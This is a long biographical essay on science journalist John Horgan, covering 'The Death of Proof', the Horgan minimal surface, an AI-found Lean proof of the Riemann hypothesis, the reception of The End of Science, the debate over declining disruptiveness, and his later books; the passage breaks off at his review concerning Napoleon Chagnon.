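# John Horgan: career of an American science writer

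## Education, first jobs and "The Death of Proof"

John Horgan, born in New York in 1953, is an American science journalist, not the former premier of British Columbia of the same name. He is best known for *The End of Science* (1996), in which he argued that science will extend its present picture of nature but make no more discoveries as deep as evolution or quantum mechanics. He worked for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* from 1983 to 1986 and for *Scientific American* from 1986 to 1997, when he lost his job in a dispute over the book. He has freelanced since. In 2005 he began teaching at Stevens Institute of Technology in Hoboken, New Jersey, where he also directs a lecture programme, the Center for Science Writings. His column, Cross-Check, ran as a *Scientific American* blog from 2010 to 2020, and since 2023 he has published it free on his website. His later books deal mostly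 with the mind, mysticism, war and quantum mechanics.

Horgan has no scientific training. He earned a B.A. in English from Columbia University in 1982 and an M.S. in journalism there a year later. He recalled in *The Horgan Surface and the Death of Proof* (2019) that his mathematical training was one college calculus course. *IEEE Spectrum* hired him as an associate editor to write and edit articles on technology and its social effects, although he did not know what an ohm was. He shared in a National Magazine Award there in 1986 and left the same year.

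Horgan was a senior writer at *Scientific American*. According to his profile at Stevens Institute of Technology, he wrote over 400 articles for the magazine, on subjects from medicine to philosophy and national security. He also edited other people's articles and managed the news section. Much of his reputation came from profiles of eminent thinkers, including the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, the physicists John Wheeler and Murray Gell-Mann, Francis Crick (the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA) and the artificial-intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky. He treated his subjects as characters, and the Crick profile was titled "The Mephistopheles of Neurobiology". Paul Gross wrote in *The Wilson Quarterly* in 1996 that the profiles explored their subjects' thinking and, "more effectively", their personalities. Horgan won the journalism award of the American Association for the Advancement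 of Science in 1992 and 1994, and the Science-in-Society Award of the National Association of Science Writers in 1993.

### The 1993 article

In June 1993 Andrew Wiles of Princeton University announced a proof of Fermat's last theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. The problem was more than 350 years old. Jonathan Piel, Horgan's boss at *Scientific American*, told him to write a long feature on mathematics. Horgan protested that he had been an English major and suggested a colleague who knew the subject, but Piel insisted, as Horgan recounted in a 2012 column, *How William Thurston (RIP) Helped Bring About "The Death of Proof"*.

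He had already covered a dispute about rigour in a news item for the August issue. In that dispute, the mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had asked their colleagues to keep conjecture clearly apart from proof. Boyer (1993), in *Rigor in contemporary mathematics*, recommended the item to a mailing list of people interested in checking proofs by computer, and was surprised that any mathematician needed to be told to separate the two.

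A traditional proof is a series of logical steps from axioms to an irrefutable conclusion. In *The Death of Proof*, the October cover story, Horgan (1993) suggested that mathematicians might have to give up that ideal and accept their results as "only provisionally true, true until proved false." He had interviewed many of the field's leading mathematicians, and he drew three kinds of evidence from them.

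One was the length of some proofs. Wiles's proof ran to 200 pages, and experts thought it might be five times as long if he spelled everything out. One observer estimated that a tenth of one percent of mathematicians could judge it, so most accepted the result on reputation. (The proof did turn out to contain an error, which Wiles later repaired.) The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, filled nearly 15,000 pages in some 500 articles by more than 100 people. Daniel Gorenstein, who had died the year before, was perhaps the only person who had ever understood all of it.

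Some proofs also depended on computers. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that four colours are enough for any map by reducing the problem to some 2,000 particular maps, which a computer took about 1,000 hours to work through. No person could repeat the calculation. Pierre Deligne, a winner of the Fields Medal (often likened to a Nobel Prize for mathematics), told Horgan that he did not believe in such proofs. "I believe in a proof if I understand it," he said. Other researchers had begun to offer probability in place of certainty. László Babai, Lance Fortnow and three colleagues had found a way to rewrite a proof so that any error spreads through the entire text. A checker can then sample a few places, and each consistent answer makes a hidden mistake less likely. However, the rewriting might turn 1,000 lines into a billion.

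Horgan's last kind of evidence was pressure from a funder, the National Science Foundation, for mathematicians to work on problems with applications. In applied work, he argued, people ask more often whether a method works than whether a statement is true.

These trends are separate and affect proof differently. A proof too long for most readers is still a proof. Grants for applied work change what mathematicians study rather than what they count as established. Even the probabilistic method rested on ordinary deduction. In Computational Complexity's *QED* (2019), Fortnow recalled that people had accused him (sarcastically, he thought) of killing mathematics, and pointed out that he and his colleagues had traditional proofs of their theorems about the method. Wiles was the most awkward case for Horgan, because he had worked almost alone for seven years without a computer. Horgan put him in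 a sidebar headed "A Splendid Anachronism?".

Horgan's reporting was much more cautious than the headline. He wrote that nobody advocated doing away with proofs altogether, and he quoted David Hoffman, a geometer who explored surfaces with computer graphics, calling proofs "the only laboratory instrument mathematicians have".

The headline and the cover picture enraged mathematicians, and Horgan later described the reaction as among the fiercest of his career. Hoffman wrote to the magazine that the article "defies logic and accuracy in favor of controversy and sensationalism", and challenged Horgan to find one respectable mathematician who would defend replacing traditional methods with video proofs. The article had opened with a picture from one such video, *Not Knot*, a computer-generated film that dramatizes a theorem by William Thurston. Thurston, another Fields medalist, was the article's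 most important source. He had told Horgan that mathematicians prove theorems "in a social context" and that the reduction of mathematics to formal proofs was a shaky idea. He had also read a draft and, by Horgan's account, liked its general thrust. After publication he too sent a letter of protest, proposing "The Life of Proof" as a better title. When Horgan telephoned to ask why, Thurston said that the article might damage his efforts to reform mathematics and that he had to distance himself from it.

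### The Horgan surface

Hoffman's second reply took longer and concerned minimal surfaces. Forstnerič (2021), in *Minimal surfaces for undergraduates*, defines these as surfaces that locally minimize area, meaning that any small enough patch has no more area than any other surface with the same edge. This is equivalent to the two principal curvatures adding up to zero at every point, so that the surface curves equally in opposite directions, like a saddle. A soap film stretched across a bent wire is an everyday example.

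For a long time geometers knew only two minimal surfaces that extend without an edge, never cross themselves and have finite total curvature: the flat plane and the catenoid, the waisted shape a soap film forms between two rings. In the early 1980s Celso Costa found a third, which looks roughly like a catenoid with a plane through its waist, the two joined smoothly by tunnels. Hoffman, Hermann Karcher and Matthias Weber later used a computer to try to add one more handle to Costa's surface.

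Their method computes each point of a surface from an integral. Following the integral around any closed loop on the surface must lead back to the starting point, so Re ∮ Φ = 0 for every loop, where Φ is the data that describes the surface. If one loop fails this test, the surface has a gap. In pictures of the new candidate every loop seemed to close, but one missed by an amount too small to see. Hoffman and Karcher (1995), in *Complete Embedded Minimal Surfaces of Finite Total Curvature*, printed the picture with the caption "The Horgan Surface" and commented that the surface "probably does not exist". In their computations the integral for that loop always kept the same sign. It could shrink towards zero, but in the limit the surface degenerated.

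The name was a joke at Horgan's expense, because they thought he believed pictures could stand in for proofs. Weber called it "a small revenge". Other mathematicians were amused but wanted a proof that the surface did not exist, and Hoffman and Karcher had only numerical evidence, an irony Horgan would enjoy pointing out. In *On the Horgan minimal non-surface*, Weber (1998) explained how the misleading pictures arise and proved that no minimal surface of the kind they show can exist. He later proved that a related surface, the "triply periodic Horgan surface", does exist.

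The example is a very strong argument for rigour, but it works less well as a refutation of Horgan, because his article had already given a similar warning. Horgan reported that computers had confirmed a conjecture of Franz Mertens for the first 10 billion whole numbers before more extensive calculations in 1984 showed that the pattern eventually breaks down.

### Second thoughts, 2019 to 2024

Horgan learned the history of the Horgan surface only in 2019, while searching for his own name online. He said he was honoured, and when asked whether he regretted the article, he answered "Hell no". He conceded only that people were still discovering new mathematical objects and proving that they exist, and that the Horgan surfaces were themselves examples. He then asked several experts how his thesis had held up and published their answers as *Okay, Maybe Proofs Aren't Dying After All*, a title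 that was about as close as he came to a retraction.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave the fullest answer, *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, which he also posted on his blog. He told Horgan that the angry letter-writers had been right. Since 1993 mathematicians had proved the Poincaré conjecture, Catalan's conjecture and much else by traditional means. Probabilistic proofs and their relatives had found uses in cryptography but none in mathematical research. Aaronson also suggested that rigour survives because if one group in a field cares about it, everything that group builds on must be rigorous too, so the pressure grows as more people collaborate.

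Aaronson was more doubtful about having computers check proofs line by line. Writing a machine-checkable proof took an enormous amount of time and gave almost no new insight, so few mathematicians bothered. He wrote that when mathematicians called a theorem proved, they meant they agreed that a strictly formal proof could be written through rote coding, which nobody intended to do. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia, went further in his reply to Horgan. He saw no evidence that software had come closer since 1993 to competing with the best human experts, and he expected progress from "a flesh and blood mathematician, not a tech industry server farm."

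Weber guessed differently, telling Horgan that he could easily imagine specialized software surpassing mathematicians at constructing proofs. In that event, he said, the death of proof "will have been averted. A Pyrrhic victory, I guess."

By 2024 Horgan had recovered his confidence. In *The "Horgan Surface" and "The Death of Proof"*, Horgan (2024) wrote that the trends of 1993 "have accelerated". His worry had also narrowed to artificial mathematicians that might construct proofs no human could follow, a depressing prospect for anyone who thinks the main purpose of mathematics is illumination.

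### The Riemann hypothesis

Ronald Graham, a mathematician at AT&T Bell Laboratories, had already expressed that worry in the original article. He told Horgan it would be discouraging to ask a computer whether the Riemann hypothesis was true and hear that it was, "but you won't be able to understand the proof."

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, the complex numbers with real part 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that, if true, this sets the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which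 a computer can check every logical step, and came with a four-page note but no paper. Within a day, the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library had checked the proof and declared "full confidence" that it was correct.

Horgan expected in 1993 that computers would help make mathematical truth provisional, but in this case they made it firmer, because the checking program's result doesn't depend on a persuasive argument or anyone's reputation. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), the program only has to confirm that each step follows from the one before. It did in a day what would normally take expert referees months or years. Deligne's complaint that a computer's mistakes are hard to find is also much weaker here, since other people can run the same proof through their own checkers. This kind of proof is stricter than anything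 Wiles submitted. Machines now do the rote coding Aaronson described, which nobody had intended to do.

Horgan had described the idea. Boyer, whose note had recommended Horgan's August news item, was leading the QED Project, which aimed to put all of modern mathematics into one database that automated checkers could verify. According to its manifesto, users would be able to build on the results "without the need for minute comprehension of the details". Horgan found the manifesto grandiose, but that phrase fits the Riemann proof well.

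Alpöge was still absorbing the mathematics in his own proof. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a version in ordinary language would run to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge had first said 250,000, but admitted that was a joke. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, as quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026). This is very nearly Graham's nightmare, and Horgan deserves credit for presenting it to a large audience 33 years early. But calling it the death of proof gets it backwards, because everybody has the proof and the loss is one of insight.

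It is unclear how long the loss will last, because mathematicians can rewrite a proof that a machine found first. Alpöge plans to write a proper version once he can simplify the argument, according to TechSpot. Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, had argued that summer that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to a proof and more for what he calls digestion, the work of explaining a result and finding its right proof. Some of that work has begun. On December 1 hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, Plus Maths reported in *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

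## The End of Science and his dismissal from Scientific American

Horgan wrote *The End of Science* (1996) much as he had written "The Death of Proof", by interviewing the leading people in a field and using what they told him to argue that it was reaching a limit. This time he covered most of science. Several eminent scientists had already predicted that their fields would soon be complete. Stephen Hawking had suggested that physicists might have a theory accounting for "all possible observations" by 1999, and the biologist Richard Dawkins had written that Darwin solved the mystery of life, leaving his successors to add footnotes. Horgan told the podcast host Matthew Sheffield, in Flux's *Science was always threatened by human limits* (2026), that the book enraged scientists partly because he had used their own words against them.

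### The argument

The book is about pure science, the attempt to understand the universe and our place in it. Horgan mostly left out applied science because he thought it too hard to predict. He summarized the argument in *The end of science* (1996), an essay adapted from the book, and again in *Why I Think Science Is Ending* (1997), which he wrote for the website Edge.

Horgan began with the limits on research. Politicians can cut its funding. Science's own discoveries also limit it: relativity rules out signals faster than light, quantum mechanics limits how precisely we can know very small things, and chaos theory limits prediction. Human brains evolved for breeding and may not be able to answer the deepest questions. But Horgan considered past success the greatest barrier. Physicists have traced all matter to a few kinds of particle and a few forces, and other scientists have put together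 a history that runs from the big bang to the evolution of human beings. In Horgan's view, this picture is essentially true, so people will still accept it in a thousand years. Because a discovery like the structure of DNA can be made only once, later scientists will add details to the picture, for example by explaining a new superconductor in quantum terms or tracing a breast cancer to a mutation.

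That leaves a few mysteries, such as where the universe came from, how life began and how matter produces a mind. Horgan doubted that scientists would ever solve them. The origin of the universe is too remote to observe, and nobody can work out how likely life or the universe was from a single example of each. But if astronomers found life that had arisen independently on another planet, biologists would have a second example. No observation would similarly help explain why there is something rather than nothing, which Horgan regarded as the biggest mystery.

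Scientists too ambitious to settle for details therefore turn to what Horgan called ironic science, speculation that resembles philosophy or literary criticism. He wrote that it can be interesting and provoke further comment but does not converge on the truth. His main example was string theory, in which all matter and energy, and even space and time, arise from tiny strings in ten or more dimensions. The strings would be about 10⁻³⁵ metres long, a hundred billion billion times smaller than a proton. Horgan wrote that physicists would need an accelerator 1,000 light-years around to probe that scale directly. He put theories of parallel universes, psychoanalysis and Marxism in the same category. The philosopher Karl Popper had called psychoanalysis pseudoscience, but Horgan thought that a mean word. He valued the best ironic science for keeping people in awe of the universe.

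The closing chapter, "Scientific Theology, or the End of Machine Science", is much stranger. It concerns physicists such as Freeman Dyson and Frank Tipler, who imagined that intelligent life might evolve in the far future into a cosmic computer with godlike powers. Horgan predicted that even such a mind would try and fail to explain its own existence, and that greater intelligence would only leave it more baffled. In *My Doubts about The End of Science* (2023) he admitted that he had reached this conclusion in 1981 during a psychedelic trip in which he became the computer at the end of time. Nobody can test the idea, so it is ironic science by his own definition, as he more or less conceded to Sheffield. It also leaves a gap in the argument, because a machine could discover a deeper physics and still not know why anything exists.

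### Critics and admirers

Horgan wrote in *The Final Frontier* (2006), a tenth-anniversary article for *Discover*, that more than a dozen Nobel laureates, the White House science adviser, and the editors of *Science* and *Nature* had denounced *The End of Science*.

The objection Horgan heard most was that people had also thought science was ending a hundred years earlier. In the usual story, physicists of the 1890s believed their subject was nearly finished, just before relativity and quantum mechanics overturned it, and a US patent official resigned because there was nothing left to invent. Horgan replied that no patent official ever resigned for that reason, and that physicists at the time were still arguing over whether atoms exist. He also argued that a few centuries of rapid discovery do not show that discovery will continue forever, and thought they were more likely a fluke of unusual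 social and political conditions. He is right about the reasoning, but the history supports his case less than he supposed, because the physicists of the 1890s knew they had unsolved problems and still did not foresee relativity or quantum mechanics. So the fact that Horgan saw no revolution coming is weak evidence that none will.

Other critics drew on Thomas Kuhn, who had argued that scientists periodically replace one paradigm, or framework of assumptions, with another. They suggested that we may think our picture complete only because we cannot see beyond it. Horgan answered that scientists discovered atoms, galaxies and the double helix rather than inventing them. That is a good reply to anyone who regards theories as cultural fashions, but a theory can be accurate within its range and still be replaced by a deeper one. Engineers still use Newton's laws, which work very well at everyday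 speeds, although Einstein replaced Newton's idea of space and time. Today's physics could be similarly reliable but incomplete. General relativity and quantum theory are mathematically incompatible, so at least one of them will have to be revised.

Horgan conceded that he should have defined "fundamental". In the Edge essay he proposed that the more broadly a fact or theory applies in space and time, the more fundamental it is. Quantum mechanics and general relativity apply everywhere, as far as anyone knows, while biology applies only to life on Earth. He judged that even the double helix only showed how heredity works at the molecular level and required no revision of evolutionary theory. Natalie Angier, reviewing the book for *The New York Times*, had hoped that "unifying insights" into how embryos develop would prove him wrong. Horgan replied by quoting the biologist Lewis Wolpert, who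 had said that the principles of development were understood and only details remained. But when the two met in London in 1997, Wolpert called the book "absolutely appalling", chiefly because of its treatment of neuroscience, and stalked off before Horgan could tell him that the objection was fair.

Researchers in chaos and complexity hoped to find simple rules beneath untidy systems such as economies and ecologies. Horgan lumped the two fields together as "chaoplexity" and pointed out that their best-known finding undermined this hope, because tiny initial differences in a chaotic system grow until prediction fails. In 2006 he asked Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate in physics and a veteran of the field, for its major new developments. Anderson cited work on a mathematical model that was almost two decades old.

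Reviewers for *The Economist* and *American Scientist* applied Horgan's own term, "ironic," to his end-of-science thesis because nobody could test it. Horgan had once asked Popper whether his principle that scientific theories must be falsifiable was itself falsifiable. Popper put a hand on his and gently told him that it was a silly question. Horgan gave his reviewers the same answer, adding that any forecast about human culture is an educated guess. Their criticism is only half right, because a single discovery as fundamental as evolution would refute the thesis, though no number of years without one could prove it.

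He met several of his critics on November 7, 1996, at a New York Academy of Sciences panel on science in the coming century. As he recalled in *Was I Wrong about "The End of Science"?* (2015), he arrived late, just as a former colleague was asking the panel about his book. "He's a very nice guy," said the biologist Lynn Margulis, "and he wrote a very bad book." The cosmologist James Peebles saw no end to research in his field. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould called the thesis "ridiculous". Edward Witten, the leading string theorist, predicted that the next 35 years, through 2031, would be among the greatest in theoretical physics.

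Most of these responses expressed confidence rather than making an argument. Thomas Eisner, an insect specialist, came closest to a real objection. He liked the book and required his graduate students to read it, but he told Horgan that he was wrong to equate science with the search for universal truths. Biologists had discovered how honeybees dance and how bats navigate by echo, and such findings might apply to only a few species. Horgan agreed that researchers have many such marvels left to find, so the two men disagreed mainly about whether to call that future the end of science.

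Anderson gave the thesis its nickname in a 1999 column for *Physics Today*, where he blamed the malaise in physics on "Horganism", the belief that the end of science is at hand. He feared that such pessimism would become self-fulfilling. That fear is a reason not to spread the idea, but it has no bearing on whether the idea is true. Horgan said that he loved science and considered himself a realist. In 2006 he wrote that he would hate to discourage research and that "I could simply be wrong". He later took Horganism as his Twitter handle.

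The book found some support among physicists. In *Facing the End of Science*, Horgan quoted Peter Woit as saying that Horgan "had a good case" on theoretical high-energy physics. Michio Kaku agreed that the foundations of science were largely finished, but he compared calling this the end to saying that chess is over once you know the rules. Horgan saw some merit in the comparison but answered that knowing the rules does not guarantee the application you want. Physicists worked out nuclear fusion in the 1930s, and the United States had since spent nearly $20 billion without getting a power plant. Horgan was too gloomy about some other technologies. In 2006 he wrote that no gene therapy trial had been an unqualified success, but regulators have since approved several such treatments.

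Resentment of Horgan lasted for decades. Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist who has criticized her own field for stagnating, wrote in Backreaction's *Book review* (2018) that merely mentioning his name on social media attracted hostility. She added that particle physicists disliked him even more than they disliked her.

### The dismissal

In January 1997 Horgan, still a senior writer at *Scientific American*, lectured to a packed house at McGill University in Montreal. He told McGill Reporter, in *Upsetting the scientific applecart* (1997), that he would be alarmed if an audience ever agreed with him. The magazine fired him later that year. In *Scientific American and the Collapse of Science Journalism* (2026) he wrote that advertising executives thought *The End of Science* was bad for business. He told Sheffield that by then he wanted to leave anyway and write books for a living.

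The magazine does not appear to have published its own account, so Horgan is the only source for the advertising executives' role. He was freelancing for the magazine again by 2005.

### Discoveries and a bet

When Basic Books issued a new edition in 2015, Horgan asked himself whether he took anything back and answered "Hell no," as he later did about "The Death of Proof." He wrote in the preface that no discovery since the first edition had matched heliocentrism, evolution, quantum mechanics, relativity or the big bang. That is true, but with five such discoveries in less than five centuries, a gap of thirty years is not unusual. A better argument for Horgan's view is that scientists proposed the most recent of the five around 1930, almost a century ago.

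The biologist Jerry Coyne disagreed on his blog Why Evolution Is True. In *John Horgan makes a strawman argument against "consilience"* (2021), he listed dark matter, dark energy and the Higgs boson among the things scientists had learned since 1996. Dark matter and the Higgs boson fit Horgan's argument fairly well, because astronomers had evidence of dark matter decades before the book, and physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, so its discovery in 2012 filled a known gap. Dark energy is much harder to reconcile with it. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and dark energy is their name for whatever causes this. It seems to act throughout the universe, so it ranks high by the test of breadth that Horgan had proposed the year before the discovery. He admitted in 2015 that this discovery came closest to contradicting him. In 2006 he had defended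 his argument by a different test, saying that the discovery had not led to any theoretical breakthrough.

String theory has gone much more as he expected. In 2002 he bet Kaku $1,000 that by 2020 nobody would have won a Nobel Prize for string theory or any other unified theory, and he won. The bet is a fair test of his claim about ironic science, because the physics prize usually goes to work that experiments have confirmed. But it ran for only 18 years, and Peter Higgs waited 49 years after his prediction for his prize. The result shows that string theory is very hard to test, but it doesn't show that nobody will ever test it.

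Horgan recalled in *Murray Gell-Mann and "The End of Science"* (2026) that Gell-Mann had told him string theory would probably be confirmed early in the new millennium, which has not happened. Gell-Mann later said Horgan deserved an Ig Nobel, a joke prize, for his "ridiculous theory that science is mined out". Yet when Horgan had asked him whether science was infinite, Gell-Mann said he could not tell, and added that there were also "all sorts of details" to study. Horgan thought this sounded like the end of science. Robbert Dijkgraaf, then director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, imagined in an article that physicists would turn to the endless systems they could build from known pieces. Woit commented in *Contemplating the End of Physics* that this was more or less the scenario Horgan had predicted.

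### The pace of research

People often cite Horgan in a different debate, about whether research has become slower or more expensive. In a 2018 article for *The Atlantic*, the physicist Michael Nielsen and the software entrepreneur Patrick Collison credited him with foreseeing the current stagnation. They argued that society now spends far more on science just to maintain the same rate of progress. Ritter (2026) points out in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* that productivity in the United States grows more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s, although research has expanded. Many economists think discoveries have become harder to make, while the White House science office seems to blame universities and funding agencies. The economists' explanation fits Horgan's talk of "diminishing returns". But productivity depends mainly on applied research, which his thesis leaves out, and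 expensive discoveries can still be deep.

The most famous evidence of a slowdown came in January 2023, when Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become less "disruptive". Their index depends on how later works cite a paper:

CD = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

Here A is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite the paper along with some of its references, and C is the number that cite only the references. A score of +1 means that every later work cites the paper without its references, and −1 means that every later work cites them together. Curry and Waltman (2026) explain in *Disruption eruption* that the average score fell by around 90 percent between 1945 and 2010, to nearly zero. Horgan reported the finding under the headline "Huge Study Confirms Science Ending! (Sort Of)".

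"Sort of" was about right, because a convenient new laboratory method could score very high without changing how anyone understands nature, and the average can fall simply because journals publish more routine work. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park teaches, breakthroughs still happen but make up a shrinking share of a fast-growing literature. An average cannot show whether the deepest breakthroughs have stopped, as Horgan claims.

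The decline may be partly an error. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and C are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, blamed the trend on records without references, which are more common among older works. *Nature* published their critique in August 2026. Their university, VUB in Brussels, announced that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, but the published title says only that the errors "can partially drive" it.

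Park and his co-authors replied, as they had in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), that the decline persists even in the critics' own data. They added that a fifth of those data were not research. Horgan, who described the dispute in *Ass-Kissing AI Agents Are Disrupting My Life* (2026), was delighted that the data included the Captain Underpants children's books. Curry and Waltman declined to take a side.

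### Horgan's doubts

Horgan himself may have made the most damaging criticism of the thesis. In 2020 he began to study the mathematics of quantum mechanics, a project he later turned into a book. He had written in *The End of Science* that particle physics "rests on the firm foundation of quantum mechanics", but after a few months of study he compared physics to a house of cards on a raft. The theory's predictions were still accurate, but experts could not agree on what it implies about matter, space, time or the mind. He began to wonder whether such theories are true or only tools for calculating experimental results.

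This undermines the claim that the rest of the argument depends on, that the present scientific picture is true and therefore permanent. Horgan had written in 1997 that science could continue forever if it were as ephemeral as art.

When he put these doubts to a philosophy of science group at Harvard in 2021, several people suggested that artificial intelligence might unify physics or explain the mind. Horgan referred them to his closing chapter. Their case has since grown stronger, because a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis, which people had failed to prove for 167 years. Progress in physics is harder to achieve this way, because a machine that overcomes the limits of human brains would still need experiments to find out which theory is true.

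Horgan now places his hopes in quantum computers. Terry Rudolph, a co-founder of PsiQuantum and a grandson of Erwin Schrödinger, persuaded him to take them seriously. In *The End of Physics?* (2025), a talk to physicists at Stevens, Horgan suggested that they might restore the exchange between theory and experiment that drove physics in the early twentieth century. He "reluctantly" kept his prediction that physics will never dispel the mystery of our existence. This is much safer than predicting no more revolutions in physics, since several more could occur without explaining why there is a universe.

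He still made the stronger claim to Sheffield in 2026, though, with quantum computing as a caveat, and said that the book had not been pessimistic enough. He gave consciousness research as one reason. In the 1990s its leaders seemed to be settling on a common approach, but rival theories have since multiplied, which Horgan calls "anti-progress". This supports his view that the problem of mind may be insoluble, although a young field could also have too many theories.

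His other reasons are about society. He cited the Trump administration's cuts to research and the ties between prominent scientists and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which made him doubt that the search for truth had ever been central to science. In *Seven Limits of Knowledge* (2026), a list for his first-year students, he wrote that public indifference to knowledge for its own sake was more apparent than ever in his career. In 1996 he had considered such pressures a much smaller barrier to discovery than science's own success. These pressures are reasons to fear for science, but they don't show that little is left to discover, and a later government could restore the funding.

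## Freelance work, later books and teaching at Stevens

After losing his job at *Scientific American* in 1997, Horgan made his living by freelancing and writing books until Stevens Institute of Technology hired him in 2005. He wrote for *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, *Slate*, *New Scientist* and many other publications. Some of this work was reporting, such as his 2005 investigation of the case of Andy Eller, a government biologist who lost his job after accusing the US Fish and Wildlife Service of failing to protect the Florida panther. Horgan called the agency's treatment of Eller "shameful". Editors of annual anthologies of American science writing chose Horgan's work four times between 2005 and 2009. He says on his website that none of his later books sold as well as *The End of Science*, though he says he loves them all.

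### The mind and mysticism

The biologist Lewis Wolpert complained about the treatment of neuroscience in *The End of Science*, and Horgan thought the objection fair. He returned to the subject in *The Undiscovered Mind* (1999), for which he interviewed researchers and clinicians in neuroscience, psychoanalysis, drug treatment, behavioural genetics, evolutionary psychology and artificial intelligence. He concluded that none of them had explained or healed the mind nearly as well as they claimed, and that they might never do so.

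Horgan argued that neuroscientists keep dividing the brain into more specialized parts without learning how the parts combine into a mind that perceives and decides, a problem he called the Humpty Dumpty dilemma. Studies comparing different kinds of psychotherapy tended to find that they all worked about equally well, whatever theory the therapist held, and some researchers attributed most of the effect of antidepressants to patients' expectations. Horgan concluded that Freud still had followers because nobody else had a clearly better theory or treatment, even though psychoanalysts had not proved him right. He also scorned geneticists who announced a gene for some trait and then could not replicate the finding.

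Some of the book's claims have held up better than others. In a 2018 *Lancet* paper, Andrea Cipriani and colleagues pooled 522 trials and found that all 21 antidepressants they examined worked better than a placebo in adults, though mostly by a modest margin. Horgan was right to doubt the single-gene claims of the 1990s, but geneticists with much larger samples have since found many variants, each with a tiny effect, that do replicate. According to the book's subtitle, the mind defies "replication, medication, and explanation". The claim about replication has aged badly if it means doing the mind's work, since machines now write software and prove theorems. But engineers built these machines without finding out how the brain works, so the claim largely holds if replication means copying the brain.

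A larger difficulty is that, across the two books, success and failure both end up as evidence that science is reaching its limits. Horgan argued in *The End of Science* that physicists were running out of deep discoveries because they had already made them, and in *The Undiscovered Mind* that psychologists had made hardly any because the problem was too hard. He gave separate reasons for each claim, but it is hard to say what record of research would have counted against him.

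*Rational Mysticism* (2003) examines claims that mystical experience can reveal the truth. Horgan interviewed theologians, brain researchers and advocates of psychedelic drugs, and took the hallucinogenic brew ayahuasca himself. He treated mystical experiences as real and sometimes valuable, but doubted that they reveal anything about the universe, because mystics disagree about what they have learned. He thought the experiences could, however, make people astonished to exist at all. *The New York Times* ran Dick Teresi's review under the headline "Dude, Where's My Karma?" A serious objection to the book is that its scepticism about visions as evidence also applies to the 1981 drug trip from which Horgan took the ending of *The End of Science*.

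Because of his interest in religion, Horgan went to Cambridge in June 2005 as one of ten journalists on the Templeton-Cambridge Journalism Fellowship. In the first lecture, the biologist Denis Alexander told them that the idea of a perpetual conflict between science and religion was "fallacious". Horgan, who counted 11 Christians, four agnostics, a Jew and a deist among the lecturers, was not persuaded. In September the website of *Scientific American*, which had fired him eight years before, published his report, subtitled "Science and Religion Seem as Antagonistic as Ever".

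### Brain chips

He returned to the printed magazine a month later with *The Forgotten Era of Brain Chips* (Horgan, 2005), about José Delgado, a Yale physiologist who had been famous around 1970. American scientists had since almost forgotten Delgado, and some assumed he was dead. Horgan found him in San Diego, aged about 90 and happy to talk.

Delgado wanted an alternative to lobotomy, which he considered horrendous. He built "stimoceivers", radio-controlled devices the size of a half-dollar that stimulated the brain through electrodes. He implanted electrodes in many animals and about 25 people, most of them with schizophrenia or epilepsy. When he stimulated one patient's motor cortex, the man's fist clenched though he was trying to keep it open. "I guess, doctor, that your electricity is stronger than my will," the man said. A woman who had been calmly playing the guitar smashed it against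 a wall when stimulated. In 1963 Delgado stood in a Spanish bullring and pressed a button to stop a charging bull a few feet away.

Delgado himself thought more highly of an experiment with a chimpanzee called Paddy. Whenever her implant detected a particular signal from her amygdala, a region involved in emotion, it delivered an unpleasant stimulus to another part of her brain. Within six days the signals had fallen by 99 percent. Paddy also became quieter and less motivated. Delgado speculated that the method might stop epileptic seizures, and doctors now treat some epilepsy with implants that respond to brain activity.

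Horgan gave several reasons for Delgado's disappearance. Delgado's book looking forward to a "psychocivilized society" had alarmed people. Two Harvard researchers he had briefly worked with had suggested that brain stimulation or surgery might calm black rioters. Delgado moved to Spain in 1974 and published largely in Spanish journals, and modern databases leave out much of his earlier work.

The bull experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The neurophysiologist Elliot Valenstein argued that the current had only kept the animal from running straight and had not made it less aggressive. The magazine mentioned this objection in a caption. *Tribute to Jose Delgado, Legendary and Slightly Scary Pioneer of Mind Control*, a later version for Horgan's blog, gave it a full paragraph and reported that Delgado shrugged and stood by his claim. The article drew as much interest as anything Horgan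 had written, some of it from conspiracy theorists. It also fits well with *The Undiscovered Mind*, because Delgado could produce rage with a button but told Horgan that neuroscientists had no idea how the firing of neurons encodes complex information.

### *Darkness in El Dorado*

Horgan's most disputed freelance piece is a book review concerning Napoleon Chagnon, an anthropologist who had studied the Yanomami of the Amazon rainforest since 1964 and made them famous as "the fierce people". In 1988 Chagnon reported in *Science* that Yanomami men who had killed had twice as many wives and three times as many children as those who had not, which suggested that natural selection might have favoured violent men. Horgan wrote a positive story about the study for *Scientific American*.

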